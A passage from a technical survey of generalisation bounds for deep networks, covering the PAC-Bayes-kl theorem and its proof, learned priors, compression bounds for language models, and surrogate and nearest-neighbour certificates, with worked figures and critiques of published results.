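where q and q₀ are the two densities. It is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. If Q₀ spreads its probability equally over M networks and Q always picks one of them, the divergence is ln M, which is exactly the union bound's charge.

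For deep networks, both distributions usually give each weight its own independent Gaussian. A weight with prior mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and posterior mean μ and standard deviation σ, contributes

½ [ (μ − μ₀)²/σ₀² + σ²/σ₀² − 1 − ln(σ²/σ₀²) ],

and the contributions of all the weights add up. Moving a weight by one prior standard deviation costs 0.5 nats. Narrowing its noise to a tenth of the prior's costs 1.8 nats. As σ approaches zero the cost grows without limit, so an ordinary network with fixed weights gets no bound at all from a Gaussian prior.

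### The bound and its proof

The bound also uses a KL divergence between two error rates, written in lower case:

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

This is the divergence between two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities a and b. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n examples, every posterior Q satisfies

kl( training error of Q ‖ risk of Q ) ≤ K, where K = ( KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

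The upper bound on the risk is the largest b for which kl(a‖b) is at most K, where a is the training error. This value is called the kl inverse, kl⁻¹(a, K). It has no simple formula, but a numerical search finds it in a few steps.

The proof has four steps:

1. Fix the weights w and let φ(w) be n times the kl divergence between their training error and their risk. The training error of a fixed network rarely strays far from its risk, and the average of e^φ(w) over all possible samples is at most 2√n.
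2. Because the prior does not depend on the sample, the same limit applies when w is also drawn from Q₀. By Markov's inequality, for all but a share δ of samples, the average of e^φ(w) over the prior is at most 2√n/δ.
3. For any Q and any function φ, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖Q₀) plus the logarithm of the average of e^φ under Q₀. This inequality is called the change of measure.
4. The kl divergence is convex, so the divergence between the average training error and the average risk is at most the average divergence. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

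Step 2 fails if the prior depends on the data. Step 3 holds for all posteriors at once, so a developer can search for the posterior with the smallest bound without further correction.

### A worked example

Pinsker's inequality, kl(a‖b) ≥ 2(b − a)², turns the theorem into a simpler but looser bound, risk ≤ training error + √(K/2). The table compares the two bounds for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05.

| KL divergence (nats) | Training error 10%, square-root formula | Training error 10%, kl inverse | Training error 0%, kl inverse |
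|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0% | 10.6% | 0.02% |
| 500 | 17.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 32.4% | 28.3% | 9.5% |
| 50,000 | 80.7% | 76.4% | 63.2% |

When the training error is zero, the kl inverse gives a bound of 1 − e^(−K), which is about K when K is small, whereas the square-root formula gives √(K/2). For a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, K is about 0.1, so the kl inverse gives 9.5% and the square-root formula gives 22.4%.

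A useful bound requires a KL divergence well below the number of examples. A KL divergence of 5,000 nats, for example, is about 7,200 bits, enough to store 225 weights at the usual 32 bits each. A network with a million weights can have a KL divergence this small only if most of the weights stay close to their prior distribution.

### Why flat regions are cheap

Suppose the training error of such a network stays low only if the noise on every weight is a tenth of the prior's. Narrowing all the distributions adds 1.8 million nats to the KL divergence from the prior, and the bound for 50,000 examples is 100%. If only 2,000 weights need this precision and the others can keep the full noise of the prior, narrowing adds about 3,600 nats. With no training errors, the bound is then 7.0%, ignoring the contribution from moving the means. That contribution can also be modest. Moving each of a million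 weights by a tenth of its prior standard deviation adds 5,000 nats.

The bound is therefore small when the trained weights lie in a flat region, where large random changes hardly affect the training error. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) starts from the hypothesis that stochastic gradient descent finds good solutions only when a large volume of nearly equally good ones surrounds them. The paper traces this idea to 1993 work on describing weights with as few bits as possible. Weights in a flat region need fewer bits because they can be specified less precisely.

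In 2001, Langford and Caruana computed a PAC-Bayes bound for networks with two hidden units. They measured how far each weight could move before the training error rose by about one percentage point, and used that distance to set the amount of noise added to the weight. This method does not work for large networks, because changing a single weight often has almost no effect, while changing thousands together has a large effect.

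### The first bounds below 100% for large networks

Dziugaite and Roy adjusted all the weights together. They turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. They first trained fully connected networks in the ordinary way and used the trained weights as the initial means of the posterior. They then adjusted the means and standard deviations by gradient descent on the square-root formula, with a smooth loss in place of the error count.

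They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights. This is allowed because the initial weights do not depend on the data, and it helps because training usually ends closer to them than to zero. They chose the prior's variance from a fixed grid and accounted for the choice with a union bound. The average training error of the random network cannot be computed exactly, so they sampled 150,000 networks from the posterior and used the kl inverse a second time to bound it from above. The resulting bounds hold with probability 96.5%.

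The bounds for six networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights were between 16.1% and 22.3%. The random networks had test errors of 3.2% to 3.5%, and a hold-out bound would have been about 3%. The KL divergences ranged from 5,144 to 8,558 nats, which is less than 0.02 nats per weight.

Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network on random labels. They failed to find a posterior with a small KL divergence from the prior, ending with a divergence of 201,131 nats and a margin of 135%. A network that has memorised its labels tolerates little noise in its weights, so this bound, unlike those based on network size, distinguishes memorising from learning.

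### Priors learned from part of the data

A random initial network is a poor starting point, and the KL term keeps the posterior close to it. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore compared random priors with learned ones. To learn a prior, they train an ordinary network on part of the data and centre the prior on its weights. They can then train the posterior on all the data, but the training error and sample size n in the bound must include only the examples not used to learn the prior. The table shows their best bound for each setting.

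| Dataset and network | Prior | Test error of the prior's central network | Test error of the random network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | random | 94.78% | 5.13% | 21.65% |
| MNIST, convolutional | learned on 50% of the data | 1.04% | 1.04% | 1.55% |
| MNIST, fully connected | learned on 50% of the data | 2.02% | 2.02% | 2.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | learned on 50% of the data | 16.88% | 16.86% | 19.54% |
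| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | learned on 70% of the data | 14.90% | 14.75% | 16.67% |

These bounds are close to the test errors, but the third column shows that nearly all of the learning happened while training the prior. On MNIST, training the posterior did not reduce the test error, and the KL divergence was only about 3 nats for the convolutional network and 30 for the fully connected one. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, argue that on CIFAR-10 the method amounts to an ordinary split into training and test data, with PAC-Bayes theory as an extra complication.

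The arithmetic supports them. On the 30,000 MNIST images not used to train the convolutional network's prior, the random network's average error was 1.27%. If the prior's central network had the same error on these images, an exact hold-out bound would limit its risk to 1.4% with the same confidence. This is lower than the PAC-Bayes bound of 1.55%, and it would apply to a network with fixed weights. For the best CIFAR-10 network, the same calculation gives 16.0%, compared with a PAC-Bayes bound of 16.67%.

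The PAC-Bayes bound covers all posteriors at once, which is an advantage when the posterior learns something. With a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network and a prior learned from half the data, one training objective reduced the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%. But the bound for that posterior was 37.3%, compared with 29.0% for a posterior that stayed closer to the prior and had a test error of 25.4%.

Developers can also use the bound to choose training settings without a separate validation set. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried more than 600 combinations of settings on a tenth of the MNIST training data and found that those with a smaller bound generally had a lower test error. Choosing among settings that change the prior requires a union bound, which the published figures leave out. The search covered at most 1,260 combinations for each objective, so this correction would raise the 1.55% bound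 only to about 1.7%.

Using more data to learn the prior gives a better starting point but leaves fewer examples for computing the bound. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) tests this trade-off on six datasets and finds that the best share of data to use for the prior may depend on the dataset. It also reports promising results from setting aside a small part of the prior's data to validate the prior.

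### Better formulas for training

García-Pérez and colleagues returned to priors that use no data. Most developers train the posterior on a simple formula that approximates the kl inverse, and a poor approximation gives the wrong balance between training error and KL divergence. The final bound is still computed with the kl inverse itself, so a better approximation improves the bound only by leading training to a better posterior.

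They proved two new formulas. With a for the training error, one of them is

risk ≤ a + K + √(2aK).

An earlier version had 2K instead of K. In the worked example with a KL divergence of 500 nats, the new formulas give 15.5% and 15.3%, compared with 15.6% for the formula that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues favoured and 14.8% for the exact inverse. At 5,000 nats, the old square-root formula is still the tightest of these formulas.

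A second problem is that the number of errors changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Developers minimise a smooth loss instead, but the posterior that minimises the bound on that loss does not minimise the bound on the error rate. García-Pérez and colleagues observed that the error rate is roughly proportional to the smooth loss during training, so they estimate the ratio as they train and use it to rescale the gradient.

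For a fully connected MNIST network with a random prior, the older formula led to a bound of 42.5%, and the new formula above reduced this to 33.5%. Targeting the error rate with the gradient of the kl inverse itself reduced it to 32.5%. When the weight on the KL term was also tuned, all three training objectives in the comparison reached 31.5%, close to the 31.55% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reported for a network of the same design. The main benefit of the new methods is therefore that they need less tuning.

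Their best bound on the CIFAR-10 error rate was 73.8%, for a network with only 9,946 weights. This is better than the 90% error of random guessing but useless as a guarantee. In the published version of this work, *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor (2026) call their CIFAR-10 results the first bounds on the error rate that do not rely on a data-dependent prior. In larger networks, the KL term was so large that training returned the posterior to the prior. They attribute this to a penalty that grows with the number of weights, even when the network effectively uses far fewer dimensions, and they doubt that PAC-Bayes theory in its present form can explain why deep learning works.

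### Removing waste from rescaled weights

Some of the KL divergence pays for differences that have no effect on the network's answers. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number changes nothing. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, illustrate the problem with a single hidden unit that computes w₂ · ReLU(w₁x).

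If the prior for both weights has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each posterior standard deviation equals the size of the weight's mean, then the KL divergence for w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 is 99 nats. Rescaling both weights to 1 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged and reduces the divergence to 1 nat. The bound remains valid because the theorem already covers the rescaled posterior.

Rouchouse and colleagues give an algorithm that adjusts one unit at a time and provably reaches the best rescaling for the usual Gaussian priors. They tested it on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million. The KL divergence typically fell by a factor of four and the bound by a factor of two, which brought some bounds below 100%. The gain may be smaller for posteriors trained to minimise the bound, since such training can already remove part of the waste.

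### Dirichlet-process priors

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, October 2026) proposed a prior over populations instead of weights. A Dirichlet process randomly generates probability distributions. Training turns each of these distributions into a network, so a prior over populations implies a prior over weights. Applying the same training procedure to two Dirichlet processes cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The divergence between the prior and posterior over weights is therefore at most the divergence between the corresponding Dirichlet processes, and that divergence does not depend on the size of the network.

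Vashishtha reports bounds of 8.8% to 10.3% for five MNIST networks with 0.1 to 4.2 million weights. The proof does not support these bounds, which would be remarkable for a prior that uses no labels. The calculation divides the input space into 256 cells and compares only the probabilities of the cells. Grouping inputs into cells can only reduce the divergence, so the result is a lower limit on the divergence, but the theorem needs an upper limit. For the continuous starting distribution in these experiments, the full divergence is infinite, because the posterior gives positive probability to the exact training points, which have zero probability under the prior.

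The same error appears with random labels. The penalty does not depend on the labels, so a network that had memorised random MNIST labels would also get a bound of about 9%, although its risk would be 90%.

### From the random network to the deployed one

Even a valid PAC-Bayes bound covers only the network that draws new weights for every input. Such a network may give two different answers to the same photograph, which complicates a robustness certificate. Randomising the weights can also reduce accuracy. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 reduced its accuracy to 67%.

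Most developers would rather deploy the network at the centre of the posterior. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used a random prior on MNIST, the central network had a test error of 2.57%, half that of the random network. But the theorem does not cover the central network, which could in principle be wrong on inputs that nearly all the other networks in the posterior classify correctly. The noise-based proofs of spectral-norm bounds do cover networks with fixed weights, but the error limits they give for deep networks are far above 100%.

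It is much cheaper to draw one network from the posterior and keep it. García-Pérez and colleagues mention several papers on this approach, going back to 2007. A small change to the proof shows how it works. Instead of the change of measure, multiply e^φ(w) by the density ratio q₀(w)/q(w) and average over Q, which gives the same result as averaging e^φ(w) over Q₀. Markov's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of w,

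kl( training error of w ‖ risk of w ) ≤ ( ln( q(w)/q₀(w) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The log-ratio of the posterior and prior densities at the drawn weights replaces the KL divergence, which is its average over draws from the posterior. If the prior and posterior have the same standard deviations, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of √(2·KL), or 100 nats for a KL divergence of 5,000. In the worked example, a draw whose log-ratio is three standard deviations above average raises the bound only from 28.3% to 28.9%, provided its training error is also 10%. A developer who wants to pick the best of ten draws must divide δ by ten, which adds 2.3 nats. The main drawback is that the chosen network's weights still contain random noise, so it is usually less accurate than the network at the centre of the posterior.

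A majority vote over the posterior makes the prediction deterministic and still has a risk bound. The vote is wrong on an input only if at least half of the random networks are wrong there, so its risk is at most twice their average risk. The 1.55% bound for MNIST becomes 3.1%, and the 21.65% bound becomes 43.3%. In practice, votes have much less than twice the error of the random networks. With the random prior, a vote of 100 networks had a test error of 2.61%, compared with 5.13% for the random network. A vote requires many passes for each input, and the bound for a finite vote must also allow for sampling error.

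Unlabelled data can extend the bound to the central network itself. The central network's risk is at most the random network's risk plus the probability that the two disagree on a new input, which can be estimated without labels. If they disagreed on 100 of 10,000 fresh images, the 1.55% bound would rise to about 2.7%.

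## Bounds through a compressed model, a surrogate or the learned representation

A simpler approach than PAC-Bayes uses a bound that grows with the number of bits needed to write down one trained network. The bound covers that network as it is, with no random noise in the weights. But only heavily compressed networks have descriptions short enough to give a useful bound, so researchers have looked for ways to extend the guarantee to the network they want to deploy.

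### Charging for the length of a description

The union bound can divide the total failure probability δ unequally among the M candidates. It can allow candidate h a failure probability of δ·P(h) instead of δ/M, provided that the shares P(h) do not depend on the data and add up to at most 1. Candidates with larger shares get smaller margins.

A convenient choice is P(h) = 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the number of bits the network takes up in some file format chosen beforehand. These shares add up to at most 1 if no valid file is also the beginning of a longer one. In the form used by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, the bound is

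risk ≤ training error + √( (b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The small term 2 ln b accounts for recording the file's length. With n = 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, a file of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, gives a margin of 23.6 percentage points. If the network makes no training errors, binomial tail inversion improves this to a bound of 10.5%. A margin of 10 points allows about 1,400 bits, enough for 44 weights at 32 bits each.

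A network with millions of weights can still fit into such a file, because the file only has to contain what training added. Suppose a random seed, fixed in advance, generates both the initial weights θ₀ and a large matrix P, and training is restricted to weights of the form

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where w is a list of, say, 500 numbers. If the developer rounds each number to one of seven levels, w takes up about 1,400 bits, however many weights θ has.

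Zhou, Veitch and colleagues used compression in 2019 to obtain the first error bounds below 100% for ImageNet networks. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues trained networks in random subspaces. Göring and colleagues compared the two studies and reported that the bound for a small convolutional network on MNIST fell from about 46% in the first to 11.6% in the second. The 2022 study also obtained bounds of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100, where random guessing has an error of 99%. These bounds all apply to the compressed network, which is usually less accurate than one trained without restrictions.

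### Rebuilding a model from a few training points

Some classifiers depend on only a few of their training examples. A support vector machine, for instance, places its boundary using only the training points nearest to it or on the wrong side of it, so removing the others would not change the boundary. Sample compression uses this property to bound the classifier's generalisation error.

Suppose a fixed procedure can rebuild the classifier from m of the n examples. If those m were chosen in advance, the other n − m would be an ordinary hold-out set. Since the choice may depend on all the data, the union bound must cover every choice of m examples. For m = 500 and n = 50,000, the logarithm of the number of choices is about 2,800, the same as for a classifier stored in a 4,000-bit file. At δ = 0.05, the bound is 17 points above the error rate on the remaining 49,500 examples, or 5.5 points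 if the classifier makes no mistakes on them. If the 500 examples are drawn at random, no union bound is needed and the result is an ordinary hold-out bound.

Bazinet and colleagues observe that coreset methods also fit this scheme. These methods select a small, informative part of a dataset to reduce the computation needed for training. A network trained on the selected part, with a fixed random seed, is a classifier rebuilt from those examples.

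A bound can also depend on the complexity of the data instead of the model. *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) bounds the generalisation gap of any training algorithm that ignores the order of its examples. The bound depends on the Rényi entropy of the population, which measures how evenly probability is spread across it, and is the same for a network of any size. It requires a number of examples comparable to the exponential of the entropy, which is N for a population of N equally likely examples. This makes the bound impractical for photographs, which almost never repeat.

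### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A uniform guess among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of 15.62 bits.

The description-length formula does not apply directly, because it requires independent examples and a loss with a limited range. The tokens of a text depend on each other, so Lotfi and colleagues use whole documents as examples. The loss has no upper limit, since p can be arbitrarily close to zero, so they mix the model's prediction with a uniform guess:

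(1 − α)·p + α/V,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With α = 0.1, the loss on a token cannot exceed 18.9 bits. The margin in the formula is then multiplied by the range of the loss, here 18.8 bits. A larger α narrows this range but makes the predictions worse.

They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights from scratch, allowing only compressible changes to its random initial weights. This gave an upper bound of 12.12 bits per token on the model's loss and 96.4% on the share of its top predictions that are wrong. For the same model trained in the ordinary way, the bound on the loss was 70.76 bits. But the ordinary model predicted new text much better. Its loss was 4.35 bits per token, about the same as guessing among 20 equally likely tokens, while the compressed model's was 10.53 bits, like guessing among 1,500. The compressed model also often wrote ungrammatical text.

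Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models get better bounds, but the evidence for this is thin. The bound fell only from 12.12 to 12.01 bits between 124 million and 849 million weights, and the bound on wrong top predictions did not improve steadily. However, they tuned only the smallest model thoroughly, so better bounds for the larger ones may exist.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound in which the number of examples n is the number of tokens, which is far larger than the number of documents. The difference between a token's loss and its expected value given all the preceding text is zero on average, so these differences cannot build up systematically even though the tokens are dependent. The paper therefore replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one for martingales, which covers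 sequences of this kind.

This allows much larger files. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights is about 140 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the margin for the share of wrong top predictions is about 20 percentage points. Lotfi and colleagues could therefore use publicly available models whose weights others had rounded to 2 bits after training.

| Model | What the bound covers | Bound (bits per token) | Uniform guess |
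|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, trained in compressed form | new documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, rounded after training | new next tokens in known contexts | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | new next tokens in known contexts | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | new next tokens in known contexts | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The token-level bound averages over contexts that already occur in the data, as if the next token were drawn again at every position. It does not cover new contexts, such as a prompt that a user writes tomorrow. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the bound is still informative because many different tokens can follow most contexts. They estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This is encouraging, but it comes from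 a few models in one family and does not extend the guarantee to new prompts.

The restriction matters less in antibody design, where biologists propose mutations to existing sequences. For models trained on antibody sequences, the bounds were between 1.62 and 2.41 bits, compared with 4.86 bits for guessing.

The larger LLaMA2 model has the worse bound because its file is ten times as long for the same number of tokens. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, consider models whose training data grow in proportion to their size, which makes the best use of a given amount of computation. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per weight, and with 2 bits per weight, the margin on the share of wrong predictions is about 19 percentage points for a model of any size. Finzi and colleagues replace the range of the loss with a term that depends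 on its variance. This variance and the damage from rounding the weights both decrease as models grow, so the resulting bound on the generalisation gap also shrinks.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the features active in a model's internal representation instead of the bits in its weights. For GPT-2 with 200,000 calibration samples, the bound on the loss is 14.84 bits, less than one bit better than guessing, while the measured loss is 7.37 bits. With 32,000 samples the bound is vacuous. For Gemma-2B the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing.

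### Fine-tuned language models

The description is much shorter when a developer only adjusts an existing model, because the original model was fixed beforehand and only the change to the weights has to be described. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses this to bound the accuracy of models fine-tuned on tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics problems or code with tests.

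One method first fine-tunes a teacher model without limiting its size. It then trains a student to imitate the teacher, using an update with very few adjustable numbers, sometimes only one, and rounds those numbers. The bound's complexity term depends only on the student's final update, regardless of how much computation or how many weights the teacher needed.

A language model samples its answers at random, which adds a second source of error. Zhu and colleagues express each answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the update and random noise whose distribution does not depend on the model. The usual argument then applies to both the prompts and the noise. With 10,000 training prompts, an update of 100 bits, δ = 0.05 and many sampled answers per prompt, the margin is 6.4 percentage points.

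In four areas, including programming and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the original model's. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' performance. Unlike the token-level bounds, this guarantee covers new prompts from the same source. But it holds only if the original model did not depend on the training prompts, which is hard to check for public problem sets that may have been in its pretraining data.

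### Passing the guarantee to the deployed network

Except for the models that developers actually run in rounded form, these bounds do not cover the network most people would want to use. Bazinet and colleagues turn to the inequality that linked a random network to the network at its centre. It holds for any deployed network f and any surrogate h:

risk of f ≤ risk of h + probability that f and h give different answers.

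If the network f is wrong on an input, then either the surrogate h is wrong too or the two answers differ, so f's error rate is at most h's error rate plus the rate at which they disagree. The first term requires a surrogate with a good bound of its own. For the second, each unlabelled input is either a disagreement or not, so binomial tail inversion gives an upper limit, provided that neither network was trained on those inputs. Otherwise, f can be designed and trained in any way.

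They tested the method on the two networks for which they had computed the norm-based bound, an MNIST network with 0.5% test error and a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 with 5.8%. For the disagreement term, they set aside 10,800 MNIST images and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images and ignored the labels. The bounds on the deployed networks, shown in the table, hold with about 99% confidence.

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
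|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random part of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| PAC-Bayes network with random weights | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Network with a compressed update | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Network trained on a selected coreset | 21.5% | 81.7% |

Pick-To-Learn is a sample-compression method that builds its training set by repeatedly adding the example on which the current network does worst. All five CIFAR-10 bounds are better than guessing, unlike the norm-based one.

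The best surrogate in the table is a network trained on a random part of the images and tested on the rest, so the first term is an ordinary hold-out bound and not a bound from training data. The next two surrogates come close to this. The PAC-Bayes network was pretrained on 60% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training data, and its KL divergence was only 1.6 nats. The compressed update was about 30 bytes and was added to a network pretrained on half of the data. Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge that it improved that network only marginally, if at all. The resulting surrogate had a test error of 15.0% and a bound of 20.2%, whereas a hold-out bound computed on the other half of the data would be about 16% for a network with the same error.

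The method also counts a surrogate's mistake twice whenever the deployed network is right, because the two networks then disagree and the same input increases both terms. The bound is therefore at least twice the surrogate's risk minus the deployed network's risk. For the compressed surrogate on CIFAR-10, this minimum is about 24%, even with unlimited data. A surrogate has to be nearly as accurate as the deployed network, which is hard with a small file or a small coreset.

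Bazinet and colleagues obtained the best result by choosing the surrogate with the smallest bound among many training settings, but the formula for randomly chosen training data does not correct for this selection. Correcting for it with a union bound over a hundred settings would add only a few tenths of a percentage point to the bound on CIFAR-10.

If the 9,000 CIFAR-10 images in the disagreement set had been used with their labels, an exact hold-out bound for the deployed network would have been about 6.5%, compared with 17.4% from the surrogate method. The surrogate method is therefore useful when fresh inputs are plentiful but labels for them are not. In a test with MNIST, the bound improved very little beyond one or two thousand unlabelled images. The disagreement is measured on unaltered inputs, so the method as it stands bounds only the ordinary risk.

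The surrogate can also learn to imitate the deployed network's answers on the unlabelled inputs. The disagreement limit must then hold for every possible surrogate, so the length of the surrogate's description counts in both terms. Bazinet and colleagues did this for two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and obtained error bounds below 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

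A third application needs no bound for the surrogate. Developers often round a network's weights to save memory, and the disagreement rate limits how much this can change the risk. For the two review classifiers, the risk of the best versions with 4 bits per weight was within about 2 percentage points of the original's.

### Nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer

Göring and colleagues build their surrogate by replacing the network's final layer with a nearest-neighbour vote. The last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation, from which the final layer would compute the class scores. The surrogate instead gives a new image the most common label among the k training images with the closest representations.

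To obtain valid error rates, they divide the training data into five parts, or folds, and train an extra network on each combination of four. For each of these fold networks they measure:

1. how often the nearest-neighbour vote is wrong on the fold left out of training,
2. how often the vote and the fold network disagree on the same images,
3. how often the fold network and the deployed network, which is trained on all the data, disagree on fresh unlabelled images.

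The kl inverse turns each rate into an upper limit, and the sum of the three limits bounds the deployed network's risk. The argument uses the surrogate inequality twice, first to go from the vote to the fold network and then from the fold network to the deployed one. The number, size and precision of the weights do not appear in the bound. The results below hold with 95% confidence, which accounts for choosing the best fold and the best of seven values of k.

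| Dataset | Network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small vision transformer | 12.3% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 44.6% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small vision transformer | 37.1% | 99.3% |

Göring and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result the first non-vacuous one for an unmodified deterministic network. The 94.6% bound from 2022 was already slightly better than guessing, but it applied to a compressed network. The 44.6% bound is a large improvement on it.

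The separate terms help explain why a bound is loose. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, they were 43.7%, 20.2% and 35.4%. The representation did not separate the classes well, and leaving out a fifth of the data changed many of the network's answers. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the measured rates were only 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, which add up to 8.7%. Allowances for sampling error account for most of the difference from 12.4%.

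However, the nearest-neighbour vote makes the bound looser. The images left out of a fold network's training have labels, so one can test that network on them directly. If it misclassified 5% of its 10,000 left-out images, an exact hold-out bound plus its disagreement with the deployed network would come to about 7%. The unlabelled images in these experiments were the standard test images, whose labels are public, and using those labels gives a hold-out bound of about 4.7% for ResNet-50.

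The bound's practical advantage comes from the folds, which allow the deployed network to train on every labelled image. The bound requires five extra training runs and a set of unlabelled images. Testing the fold networks directly would keep this advantage.

This also affects the comparison with Bazinet and colleagues, whose best bound for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 was 17.4%, against 13.0% in the new study. The new study's surrogates were trained on 40,000 images, while the random subsets that Bazinet and colleagues tried contained at most half of their data. Its deployed network was also more accurate, and its bound had a lower confidence level. These differences could explain the improvement even if the learned representation contributed nothing.

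### Frozen features and ImageNet-V2

The bound is simpler when the representation comes from a network trained earlier on other data. Göring and colleagues took features from DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels, and built a nearest-neighbour classifier from 40,000 labelled images in the ImageNet validation set. The classifier had an error of 20.9% on the other 10,000 images, which gave a bound of 23.1%. With the same features, the bounds were 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 12.1% on CIFAR-100.

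These hold-out bounds apply to the nearest-neighbour classifier, not to a pretrained network's own final layer. Binomial tail inversion, with the same correction for choosing k, would reduce the ImageNet bound to 21.9%. In these results, the size of the network matters little to the bound. The bound was 23.5% for a DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion weights, slightly worse than the 23.1% for one with 304 million. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 20.1% for a pretrained ResNet-18 and 65.8% for the same network with random weights.

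Göring and colleagues also report a bound of 43.0% on ImageNet-V2, a later set of images gathered by a similar procedure, and say that their certificate extends to distribution shift. It does so only in a weak sense, because they built the classifier from labelled ImageNet-V2 images and tested it on other ImageNet-V2 images. The result is an ordinary hold-out bound for a second population, and nothing measured on ImageNet guarantees an error rate on ImageNet-V2. Zhu and colleagues' bound for shifted data also requires labelled examples from the new population.

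Sample size explains the wider gap on ImageNet-V2 (5.5 percentage points instead of 2.2) better than the harder setting they attribute it to. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, which leaves 2,000 for evaluation. With 2,000 images, their formula gives a margin of about 5.5 points for an error of 37.5%.

### Destroying the class geometry

Göring and colleagues argue that networks generalise because their representations place images of the same class close together. To test this, they trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on photographs of house numbers, and added to the loss the average squared cosine similarity between the representations of images from the same class, computed at every hidden layer. This penalty is smallest when the representations are at right angles, so it pushes them apart. It does not directly constrain the network's answers.

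Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from random guessing, and the nearest-neighbour vote got worse too. This happened with all four activation functions tested, using one random seed and the same penalty strength for each.

They conclude that class geometry is a cause of generalisation. The experiment shows that a network can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise poorly when this geometry is missing. But a strong penalty on every hidden layer probably changes other properties too, such as how sharply the outputs vary between training points, and the experiment does not separate these effects. The nearest-neighbour error also unsurprisingly follows the test error, since it too is an error rate on unseen images, for a classifier that uses the same features.

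Their experiment with noisy weights, mentioned earlier, suggests one reason PAC-Bayes bounds are often loose. The ResNet18's accuracy fell to 67%, but a nearest-neighbour vote on the noisy network's representations was still 84% accurate. Much of the drop therefore came from the final layer, and a PAC-Bayes bound that adds noise to all the weights includes it.

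## How robustness and generalisation affect each other

Most of the bounds described so far limit how often a network errs on unaltered inputs. Limiting how often an adversary can make it err is harder, because networks lose far more robustness than accuracy when they move from training data to new inputs. Researchers have measured this loss many times and changed how they train networks as a result. They have also tried to use robustness as evidence that a network generalises, but this has not yet produced an error limit better than a hold-out bound.

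### Robust overfitting

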